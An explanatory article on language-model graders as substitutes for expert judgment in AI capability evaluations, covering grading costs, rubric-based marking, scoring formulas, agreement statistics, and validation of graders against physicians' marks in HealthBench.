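# Language-model graders as substitutes for expert judgment in capability evaluations

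## What does a model grader do, and what does expert grading cost?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, mark each piece of work it produces, and average the marks to get a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, describes grading by programs, by people and by language models. Programs are fast and cheap and give the same answer every time. Subject experts set the standard for the other two methods. Evaluators use language models when the work is too varied for a program to check and there is too much of it for people to read.

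A model grader (also called an "LLM judge", "autograder" or "verifier") is a language model that marks the work of another system, the graded model. In most expert-level tests, the grader works from a rubric, a written list of what good work on a task must contain or avoid, usually with points or weights. Each line of the rubric is a criterion, which the grader normally marks as met or not met. For some tasks, the grader also gets a reference answer, a solution known to be right. To check the grader's marks, evaluators have experts mark a sample of the same work (the validation set) and compare the results. The grader makes a false pass when it accepts something that experts reject, and a false fail when it rejects something that they accept.

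### Why a program cannot mark open-ended work

Some work ends in an answer that a program can check. A competition mathematics problem has a number as its solution, and a multiple-choice question has a letter. Code has unit tests, which run it on known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProfBench*, Nvidia's benchmark of professional tasks, that few other kinds of work can be checked this way. One of their finance tasks is to write an investment memo on an organization that raises money for vaccines on the capital markets. The memo must explain how the organization raised its money, what risks it faces and whether it has succeeded, and then propose three to five other causes that could raise money the same way. Two bankers could write excellent memos with hardly a sentence in common, and their lists of causes might not overlap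 at all.

Researchers in translation and summarisation have long had automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. Their designers intended them for short outputs with an available reference text. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a paper on building rubrics, describes their correlation with expert judgment as weak for work such as financial research reports.

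Tests can go wrong even for code. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at a particular path, an agent can write a working script and still fail. In another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. It found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, but failed the test as written.

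Running the code also leaves some of the grading undone. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent, given a machine-learning paper, can write from scratch the code that reproduces its results. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, propose the benchmark as a measure of autonomy for the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, so the marks may matter. One criterion for one of the papers is that the recorded scores show a fall in average performance, across every configuration, when a certain term is removed from the method. The agent may have recorded those scores in any file and under any name, so somebody has to find them and decide whether they show what the paper claims.

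### What an expert's marks cost

The clearest figures on the cost of expert grading come from office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, collected tasks from 44 occupations, with products such as slide decks, spreadsheets and engineering drawings. An expert in the occupation receives the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks the work. Monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes for an expert's first review of a task, which is worth $86 at the occupation's median wage. The true cost is probably higher, as Patwardhan and colleagues concede, because they recruited people with long experience, who earn more than the median. A professional takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, so the first review takes over a quarter as long as the task itself.

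Expert grading is expensive because each task needs more than one review. Each graded model produced three deliverables for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each deliverable, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took more than an hour, so each new model requires roughly a working year of expert time. If every comparison took as long as a first review, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000, though an expert who already knows the task is presumably faster.

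Expert grading costs even more when the task is replicating research. Starace and colleagues found that marking a single attempt at one paper could take an expert tens of hours. Their rubrics have 416 criteria per paper on average, and they split each criterion until they thought an expert familiar with the paper could check it in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, a full marking would take about 104 hours. For their own cost comparison they assumed only 12 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour, or $1,200 per attempt. This is low compared with "tens of hours", so the saving from a model grader is if anything larger than their comparison suggests. A full run of the benchmark has three attempts at each of 20 papers, which comes to $72,000 of expert time per graded model. They estimate that letting an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model work on one paper for 12 hours costs about $400, a third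 of the $1,200 for marking the attempt.

Experts are also hard to find. Wang and colleagues used 38 specialists from eight countries for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each specialist had to pass a test in their own field, and none could contribute more than five tasks. Evaluators who want grades within days of a model's release cannot easily assemble such a group each time.

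### Three forms of marking

The idea of using language models to grade answers caught on in 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described their paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), as the first systematic study of the approach. Their model grader either chose between two answers or gave one answer an overall score. Expert-level benchmarks have since added grading by criterion, and most model graders now use one of these three methods.

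In a pairwise comparison, the grader receives the task and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This requires no scale and reveals small differences that an absolute score might miss. But the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 190 for twenty. Evaluators can avoid this growth by comparing every model's work with the same reference. GDPval uses a human professional's work as the reference, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

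An overall score needs only one model call per piece of work. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a score out of ten, but warned that such scores may be unstable because different graders can use the scale differently. A single score also combines qualities that an expert would judge separately, so an accurate but badly organised report can get the same score as a well-organised but inaccurate one. *CalibratedRubric* adds that an answer can still get a higher overall score for being long.

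In criterion-by-criterion marking, the grader decides whether the work meets each line of the rubric, and a fixed formula combines the decisions. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, makes a separate model call for each criterion, because a grader that marks a whole rubric at once tends to let its impression of one criterion affect the others. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, traces the spread of rubrics into benchmarks for medicine, law and finance. Any of the three forms can include a reference answer.

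The 2023 study also found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges over 80% of the time, as often as humans agreed with each other, and people still quote this figure in support of model graders. Zheng and colleagues used 80 general questions, such as a request for a travel post about Hawaii or the value of a polynomial at a given point, and 58 human judges, most of them graduate students. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4's choice between two answers matched a human's 85% of the time, and two humans matched 81% of the time. Both numbers leave out every vote for a tie. With ties counted, they fall to 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%. The judges were choosing which chatbot answer they preferred, and didn't have to know whether a drug dose was right or whether an experiment supported its conclusion, so the result provides little evidence of how well a model can mark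 expert work.

### A grading call, step by step

HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians, is a typical example of model grading. It has 5,000 conversations about health and more than 48,000 criteria that physicians wrote, or about ten per conversation. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a port of the benchmark to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the software grades a response by sending the grader the full conversation, a single criterion and an instruction to reply in a fixed format. The grader returns "met" or "not met" with a sentence of explanation. The software makes a separate call for each criterion, without including the previous criteria or the grader's replies.

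PaperBench needs more preparation, because the work to mark is a whole folder of code. For each criterion the procedure runs as follows.

1. The evaluators have already copied the submission to a clean machine and run its main script. Any results in the folder therefore come from the code, and the agent cannot simply have typed them in.
2. The software picks out the files that matter for the type of criterion: source code if the criterion concerns the implementation, output files if it concerns the results. If these exceed what the model can take in at once, the software shows the grader a list of file names, has it rank them by relevance and keeps only the top ten.
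3. The grader receives the paper, clarifications from the paper's author, some of the neighbouring criteria for context, the selected files and the criterion itself.
4. It writes down what a correct solution would look like, compares the files with that description, and gives a 1 or a 0 with its reasons.
5. Another model, GPT-4o, reads this answer and extracts the number, a short summary and a flag for answers without a valid score.

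File selection is a weak point. The grader is told that it has every file from the submission and should count anything missing as a failure by the agent, but for a long submission it gets only some of the files. If the ranking drops the file that holds the right code, the grader will follow its instructions and produce a false fail.

At the other extreme, the ProfBench grader of Wang and colleagues receives only the response and the criterion, without the task. The grader is a model that answers with a single word, yes or no, without step-by-step reasoning. This can work because the experts wrote each criterion to stand alone. For example, one criterion requires the vaccine memo to state that a breach of the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A grader needs no training in finance to check for that statement, because the expert has already specified what the memo should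 say. PaperBench also uses yes-or-no marks against an expert's rubric, but a grader judging whether code implements a method correctly needs much more expertise, because it has to know what correct code would look like.

### From marks to a score

HealthBench divides the points that a response earns by the positive points available, according to Inspect Evals:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

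Here *p* is the number of points a criterion carries, which can be negative, and *m* is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not.

Suppose a user writes that they have had crushing chest pain for an hour. The rubric gives +10 for telling them to call an ambulance, +5 for explaining the urgency, +5 for asking what medicines they take, and −8 for stating a wrong drug dose. A response that meets the first two criteria, omits the question about medicines and states a wrong dose earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 of 20 possible points, a score of 0.35. If the grader overlooks the wrong dose but marks everything else correctly, the response earns 15 points and scores 0.75, more than double. Noticing the wrong dose takes some knowledge of medicine, while anyone can see whether a response mentions an ambulance.

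Because the denominator excludes the negative criteria, a response can score below zero. The lowest possible score here is −8/20, or −0.4. The port keeps negative scores for individual responses but clips the final average to the range from 0 to 1. A model with a negative average would therefore get the same published score as one whose responses met none of the criteria.

Other benchmarks avoid negative points. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research reports on everyday and work questions, scores each task by dividing the weight of the criteria met by the weight of all criteria. Every task then counts equally, however long its rubric. If the chest-pain penalty became a positive criterion, "states no wrong dose", with weight 8, the same response would score 15/28, or 0.54, compared with 0.35 under HealthBench's rule. If the grader overlooked the error, the response would score 23/28, or 0.82.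 Neither rule is wrong, but readers need to know which one was used to interpret the scores.

PaperBench arranges its criteria in a tree. At the top stands the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper. Below it come the main contributions, then their parts, and so on down to the individual criteria at the ends of the branches (the leaves). The grader marks only the leaves, each as 1 or 0. Every node above them gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it:

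$$S_{\text{node}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, S_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The sum runs over the node's children, *w* is each child's weight in the rubric relative to its siblings, and the value at the top is the final score. For example, a tree might have two branches, "the method works" with weight 3 and "the results match" with weight 1. The method branch has four equally weighted criteria and three pass, so it scores 0.75. The results branch has two equally weighted criteria and one passes, so it scores 0.5. The submission's final score is (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5) / 4, or about 0.69.

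A wrong mark on one of the method criteria would change this score by 0.19, and one on a result would change it by 0.125. The real rubrics have between 69 and 1,963 leaves, so a single mistake usually changes the total very little, and random mistakes partly cancel. If a grader is consistently lenient or consistently strict, its mistakes don't cancel, however many leaves there are.

The tree gives partial credit because Starace and colleagues wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average score in their main experiment, 21.0%. It scored 35.4% on writing the code, 1.8% on getting the code to run as required and 0.7% on matching the paper's results. The 21.0% therefore mostly reflects credit for writing code rather than for reproducing findings.

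The choice of grader is part of the measurement, just as the scoring formula is. The original HealthBench used GPT-4.1 as its grader, while the Inspect Evals port uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini by default. On 250 conversations from the benchmark's hard subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 in the port, compared with 0.02 in the original paper. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 0.32 in both, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 in the port and 0.16 in the paper. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the grader. The hard-subset run used only a quarter of the subset's conversations, and when the port's maintainers compared three small models against physicians' marks, they found no significant difference between the three models. Still, it is not safe to compare scores from different graders.

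### What a model's marks cost

Starace and colleagues calculated the cost of grading one PaperBench submission with each of several models, using public prices from March 2025. The last row shows the cost they assumed for an expert.

| Who marks one submission | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 |
| o3-mini | $66 |
| o1-mini | $72 |
| GPT-4o | $120 |
| o1 | $830 |
| Expert, 12 hours at $100 | $1,200 |

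They chose o3-mini, whose grades were about as close to human grades as o1's, at less than a tenth of the price. Grading the 60 submissions in a full run would cost about $4,000 instead of $72,000. These models and prices are now old, but expert time has presumably not become cheaper.

The model graders in the table cost from $8 to $830, so no single figure represents them. The most expensive saves less than a third of the cost of an expert. Most of the cost comes from input. Each criterion gets its own call and each call includes the paper again, so o3-mini processed some 50 million tokens (word fragments) of input per submission and generated only 2 million. Dropping the criteria about running the code and matching results lowers the cost to about $10, but the score then covers only whether the code looks right. Starace and colleagues also tried having the grader mark whole branches of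 the tree in one call. This cut the cost tenfold and barely changed the score of the one submission they show, but they saw unsatisfactory results elsewhere and call the method experimental.

Model grading costs very little when the inputs are short. Wang and colleagues ran their graders on half of ProfBench, roughly 3,700 marks. The cheapest of the strong graders, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, cost $0.50 in total. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, cost $41.46, or about a cent per mark. By comparison, the o3-mini grader averages about 16 cents per criterion on PaperBench.

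None of these prices includes writing the rubric. Each PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours of labour, spread over several weeks from the first reading of the paper to final approval, and one of the paper's original authors checked it. A ProfBench specialist spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which covered writing the task, writing 15 to 60 criteria and marking three responses. Reviewers flagged 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls the cost of expert-written rubrics "severe". But evaluators pay it once per task and can reuse the rubric for every later model, and an expert marking criterion by criterion would need the rubric too. In GDPval, experts compare two pieces of work without a rubric, so moving a benchmark like it to a criterion-by-criterion grader would add the cost of writing rubrics.

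The validation set takes expert time too. In ProfBench, the specialists marked all 7,347 pairs of response and criterion by hand. For 1,127 of those pairs, Wang and colleagues paid two more specialists from the same field to repeat the marking.

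## What does a figure for agreement with experts mean?

In a validation set, experts and the model grader mark the same work. Evaluators summarize how closely the two sets of marks agree in a single number. Papers use different measures for this, and the same grader can score very well on one and very poorly on another.

### Yes-or-no marks

Raw agreement is the share of marks on which grader and expert coincide. When each criterion is either met or not met, every pair of marks falls into one of four groups. Let *a* be the number of criteria that both mark as met, *b* the false passes, *c* the false fails, and *d* the number that both mark as not met. Then, for *n* marks in all,

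$$\text{raw agreement} = \frac{a+d}{n}$$

If experts mark 90% of the criteria as met, a grader that answers "met" every time without reading the work has 90% raw agreement with them.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if both markers kept their overall proportions of "met" and "not met" but assigned the marks at random. For the grader that always answers "met", *P*ₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. Many papers attach verbal labels to kappa, which *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 1977 scale. On that scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels are conventions and don't take into account what the marks are for.

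Macro-F1 computes one accuracy score for the "met" class and one for the "not met" class, then averages them:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+b+c} + \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}\right)$$

The grader that always answers "met" gets an F1 of 0.95 on the first class and 0 on the second, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.47. HealthBench and PaperBench both use macro-F1, as Wang and colleagues note, and *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, follows them. Coin flips get a macro-F1 of about 0.5 when half the criteria are met, so a score of 0.5 shows almost no agreement beyond chance, whereas a kappa of 0.5 shows a good deal.

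The table compares this grader with one that reads the work and correctly marks 90% of the met criteria and 90% of the unmet ones. The last column, balanced accuracy, is the average of those two percentages.

| Grader and criteria | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "met"; 90% are met | 90% | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Right on 90% of each kind; 90% are met | 90% | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
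| Right on 90% of each kind; 50% are met | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Raw agreement does not distinguish the three rows. Something similar happens with real graders. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared two models' choices between pairs of research plans with the majority vote of three experts. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27, respectively.

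Kappa can fall when one mark becomes rare, even if the grader is equally skilled. This is why it drops from 0.80 in the second row to 0.59 in the third. In extreme cases kappa means little, because it can be low even when the marks mostly agree. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, the two sets of marks for the form of a summary matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the marks fell into one category, which made chance agreement about as high as the real agreement.

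One proposed correction assumes that both marks are equally common. Chance agreement is then always one half, and the corrected figure for yes-or-no marks is 2*P*ₒ − 1. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports this figure alongside kappa. But the figure is 0.8 for the grader that always answers "met", so the original problem returns.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure in the table's last column because it doesn't depend on how common each mark is. Their argument starts from what a grader does to a score. If a fraction *x* of criteria is truly met, the grader will record

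$$y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-x)$$

where TPR is the share of met criteria that it passes and FPR is the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly passes. A true difference between two models therefore shrinks by the factor TPR − FPR, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A grader with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the difference.

In a safety-testing example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Grader A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15% of the acceptable responses. Grader B caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 8%. B scores higher on raw agreement (0.90 against 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), while A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better grader. That is right for comparing models, because A preserves 61% of a true difference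 between them and B only 49%. But B is better for estimating the violation rate itself, since it would report about 12% and A about 20%, when the true rate is 8.3%.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. The grader with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked models best in 75% of the choices, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for raw agreement. They drew each grader's error rates at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so half of the simulated graders were worse than chance. Real candidate graders are much more alike, so the gaps between measures could well differ for them.

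The figure can also depend on whether results are pooled across criteria and on how many marks graders can choose from. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three model graders on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but on single criteria it ranged from 0.34 for one grader to 1.00 for another. When *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports, allowed only "met" and "not met", the macro-F1 between graders and humans was between 0.72 and 0.76. Adding a third mark for partial credit lowered it by about 0.20.

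### Scores on a scale

For scores on a scale, exact matches are too strict a test, because a 4 against a 5 is a smaller error than a 1 against a 5. The mean absolute error averages the size of the gap between the human score *H* and the grader's score *A*:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |H_i - A_i|$$

Mean absolute error doesn't show whether a grader scores work higher or lower than experts do. A grader that is always one point too harsh has the same mean absolute error as one that is one point too harsh on half the work and one point too generous on the other half.

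Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and asks whether grader and expert put the work in the same order. The usual version is Spearman's:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between an item's rank in the two lists. The value is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and the formula holds when no two items tie. Pearson's correlation, another common choice, uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line.

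Correlation does not change when a grader lowers every score by the same amount. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical grader that scores 0.3 points below humans on a scale from 0 to 1. Its Pearson correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. They therefore use correlation only as a first test, to reject bad graders. Of the 36 graders that passed it, 9 failed the second test, which used kappa.

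Ties are a further problem for rank correlation. If a grader gives 100 pieces of work scores from 1 to 5, many must share a score. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that statisticians still dispute how well rank correlation handles ties.

Correlation also depends on how varied the work is. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), graders and humans scored how likely two database entries were to describe the same thing. The rank correlation between them was 0.78 to 0.87 for pairs that didn't match, but 0.23 to 0.41 for pairs that did. The humans gave matching pairs 9.8 on average, which left few differences in rank for the graders to reproduce. A validation set that mixes excellent work with terrible work will produce a high correlation even if the grader cannot separate good from excellent.

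### GDPval's measure and the strength of the graded model

In GDPval, where a marker compares a model's work with a human professional's, the mark is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues define agreement as the average of

$$1 - |H - A|$$

which is one minus the mean absolute error. They use the same formula for two experts, with the second expert's mark in place of *A*. Coin flips between the two pieces of work score 50%, and so does a grader that always declares a tie, plus a little for the ties that experts also see.

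If there are no ties, a grader that always prefers the human's work will agree with the experts 87.5% of the time on a weak model that wins 12.5% of its comparisons, but only 50% of the time on a model that wins half. A reported agreement of 75% would therefore be evidence of skill for the second model, but for the weak model it would be lower than a grader could get without reading the work.

The same effect inflates agreement between experts. Two experts who each picked the weak model's work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons (0.875² + 0.125²), compared with 50% for the model at parity. Patwardhan and colleagues found that grader-expert and expert-expert agreement were both highest for less capable models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Their overall figures, 66% between the grader and an expert and 71% between two experts, are averages over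 models of different strength.

Kappa would remove this effect, since it is 0 in both cases for the grader that always prefers the human. Patwardhan and colleagues decided against it because their marks have an order, with a tie ranking between a win and a loss. This is a weak reason, because weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and other papers use it on ordered scales.

### Experts as the yardstick

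A figure such as 0.69 is hard to interpret alone, whatever the measure. Evaluators usually compare it with the agreement between experts, because a grader can hardly be expected to match an expert better than another expert does. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader on open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 marks (kappa 0.82). The grader agreed with one of them on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64). This gap of five to eight points in raw agreement means that the grader disagreed with the reviewers about twice as often as they disagreed with each other.

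Agreement between people, the standard for judging a model grader, varies a great deal. In ProfBench, specialists marking the same criteria reached 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two markers. Han and colleagues measured 0.80 between people who compared short answers with a reference answer. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional reasoning, two experts reached only 0.589.

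Low agreement between experts may reflect real differences of professional opinion, but it may also come from a vague rubric. If a criterion is that a memo "adequately discusses the risks", two bankers can disagree without either making a mistake. A grader can then easily match the experts' level of agreement. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning about human-rights cases. Their agreement was 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is also corrected for chance. Three model graders agreed with each other far better, at 0.41, which would usually make them look more reliable than the people, but their rank correlation with the average human score was just 0.16 to 0.33.

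A grader can also agree with experts as often as they agree with each other while making quite different mistakes. Suppose two experts agree on 60 of 100 criteria. On each of the other 40, the grader's mark must match one expert or the other, so a grader that flips a coin will match each expert on about 20. If it also gets 48 of the 60 undisputed criteria right, it will agree with each expert on about 68 of the 100. That is higher than the 60% agreement between the experts, even though the grader is wrong on a fifth of the undisputed criteria.

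Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They used a public set of sentence pairs for which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Overall, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 between people and 0.72 between a Claude model and the human majority, so the model seemed as good as a person. On the 58% of items where all five people had agreed, the model's figure was 0.83. The human figure on these items is 1.00 by construction, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but the model still answered 11% of them wrongly. Its higher figures on disputed items offset this. Where four of the five people had agreed, alpha was 0.39 between people and 0.66 between the model and the majority. Where fewer had agreed, the figures were 0.04 and 0.37. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting clear and disputed items separately.

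Comparing a grader with a panel's majority further exaggerates how well it matches experts. If three experts each give the correct mark 85% of the time and err independently, any two of them will agree on 74.5% of marks. Their majority will be right 94% of the time, so a grader exactly as good as one expert will agree with it on 81%. The fair comparison is with single experts, as PRBench and Han and colleagues do.

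Even then, the verdict can depend on the measure. In PRBench, GPT-4.1 as a grader had an average kappa of 0.605 with the two experts, above their 0.589 with each other, but its macro-F1 was 0.802, below their 0.813. Differences this small probably mean nothing, and validation sets are often too small to show whether they are real. With 200 marks, as in the exam study, an agreement of 89.5% has a margin of error of about four points either way. The true margin is wider because those marks covered only 11 questions. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Metric Match* that estimates from small samples can vary too much to be of much use to evaluators.

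### Criteria, total scores and rankings

The comparisons so far have been between single marks or scores, but readers of a benchmark mostly see totals and rankings. Errors in single marks affect totals and rankings differently.

Take a submission that meets 50 of 100 equally weighted criteria, and a grader that errs on 10% of them. If the errors are random, about five will be false passes and five false fails, and they roughly cancel. The total will scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3 points. If all ten errors are false passes, the total is 60. Raw agreement is 90% either way. Over 100 such tasks, the random scatter in the average shrinks to 0.3 points, but the one-sided error remains at 10. (Random errors cancel like this only near the middle of the scale; a strong submission offers more chances for false fails than for false passes.)

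To detect one-sided error, evaluators have to keep the sign of the difference between the grader's score and the human score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report each grader's "offset", its average score minus the average human score. The offset depends on how researchers combine the human scores. In a set of essays by language learners, nearly half of the averaged human scores fell exactly halfway between two levels. One grader's offset was −0.46 levels when the researchers rounded those scores up, −0.23 when they didn't round, and almost exactly 0 when they rounded down.

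The direction of the graders' errors also differs between studies. The exam grader's most common error was a false pass, while the graders in the research-plan study were stricter than the experts about whether a plan met its criteria.

Repeating the marking doesn't remove one-sided error, because model graders tend to repeat their mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how three language models had answered 84 items that another grader, a fast classifier called Jev, had got wrong with high confidence. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Agreement between two model graders is therefore weak evidence that either agrees with experts.

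Grader error can affect rankings less than totals, since a grader that adds ten points to every model's score leaves the order unchanged. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two model graders had a kappa of 0.80 on single responses but ranked eight models in the same order. They had marked almost five million responses, enough for nearly all random error to average out. Both could still share an error that no human had checked for. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, compares its grader with three legal experts and reports agreement on single criteria (79%, with a kappa of 0.589) separately from its comparison of the rankings of six models.

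One-sided error does upset a ranking when it differs between models. Wang and colleagues measure this by calculating a grader's bias for each graded model,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(c_i^{\text{grader}} - c_i^{\text{human}}\right)$$

where *c* is 1 for a criterion marked as met and 0 otherwise. They then subtract the lowest bias from the highest. A grader that adds eight points to every model gets a bias index of 0. One that adds eight points to the first model and two to the second gets an index of 6, and can reverse the order of two models that are five points apart. Santos and colleagues call their grader's leniency preferable for a benchmark that ranks models, but this holds only if it is equally lenient to all of them.

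A high rank correlation can also hide errors among the top models, where they matter most. Santos and colleagues ranked 21 models with scores from 4.18 to 9.10 out of ten, and the top five are within 0.27 points of each other. Any competent grader will separate the top from the bottom. If a grader reversed the order of the top five and ranked the other 16 correctly, its rank correlation with the true list would still be 0.97.

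## How closely do model graders match physicians?

When OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, it also published a large set of physicians' marks so that anyone could test a grader against them. Several teams have since done so, and others have run their own validations with oncologists and other specialists. In most of these studies, graders agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. This standard is easier to reach than it sounds, because physicians don't agree with each other very often.

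### HealthBench's validation set

HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, but its validation set covers only 34. These "consensus criteria" recur across many conversations and describe general behaviour, such as sending a user with an emergency to urgent care. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 items, each being one criterion applied to one response. Of these items, 94% have marks from exactly two physicians.

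HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these marks. The physicians' macro-F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, reran GPT-4.1 on 3,000 of the items and reproduced the result, with a macro-F1 of 0.707.

When two markers pass the same share of criteria, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ)/2, so GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42, near the bottom of the "moderate" band. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and disagreed on 22.5% of items. If every item had exactly two physicians, their kappa with each other would be about 0.36 and their macro-F1 about 0.68. GPT-4.1 therefore matches physicians about as well as they match each other. But under the same assumption, when one physician marks a criterion as not met, the second agrees only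 about half the time.

In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) used part of the same validation set to choose a grader for a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The table shows how five candidate graders did on items where the physicians agreed. False passes are given as a share of the criteria that physicians marked as not met, and false fails as a share of those they marked as met.

| Grader | False passes | False fails | Balanced accuracy | Raw agreement |
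| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 30% | 76% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 31% | 19% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32% | 16% | 76% | 82% |
| Nemotron-253B | 45% | 7% | 74% | 87% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 55% | 4% | 70% | 89% |
| Always answers "met" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 85% |

GPT-5 scores 13 points lower on raw agreement than a grader that never reads the response. But its balanced accuracy is 76%, the same as GPT-OSS-120B's and higher than Llama's 70%. GPT-5 distinguishes met criteria from unmet ones as well as any of the other graders, but its threshold for passing a criterion is stricter. Ren chose GPT-OSS-120B, whose overall pass rate was about 4 points below the physicians' 77%, while GPT-5's was nearly 19 points below. If an evaluator replaced Llama with GPT-5, scores on positive criteria would fall sharply even if the graded models stayed the same.

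Most of a HealthBench score comes from criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, but the validation set contains none of these. *Does the Citation Matter?* used 41,180 HealthBench criteria to grade AI Overviews, and 85% of them were each specific to a single conversation. GPT-4.1 may well do better on such criteria, because they often state the exact fact to look for. It could also do worse, because some depend on drug doses or local guidelines that general criteria never mention.

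### A check on conversation-specific criteria

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations, with about 13 criteria each, to Japanese medicine. Two physicians marked one model response per conversation, with a kappa of 0.51, and a group of the paper's authors that included physicians then settled the disagreements. That kappa is clearly higher than the 0.36 estimated above for the consensus criteria. This fits the idea that specific criteria are easier to mark consistently, though the countries and responses also differ.

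All nine grader configurations in the study matched the settled marks better than the two physicians had matched each other. The best, a small open-weight model (Qwen3.8-27B) with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, had a macro-F1 of 0.851, compared with 0.756 between the physicians. This comparison favors the graders, because settled marks are less noisy than one physician's. The individual physicians matched the settled marks slightly better than the best grader did, at 0.858 and 0.898, but they had an advantage because the settled marks came largely from their own. The study therefore can't show whether the best grader or the physicians are better.

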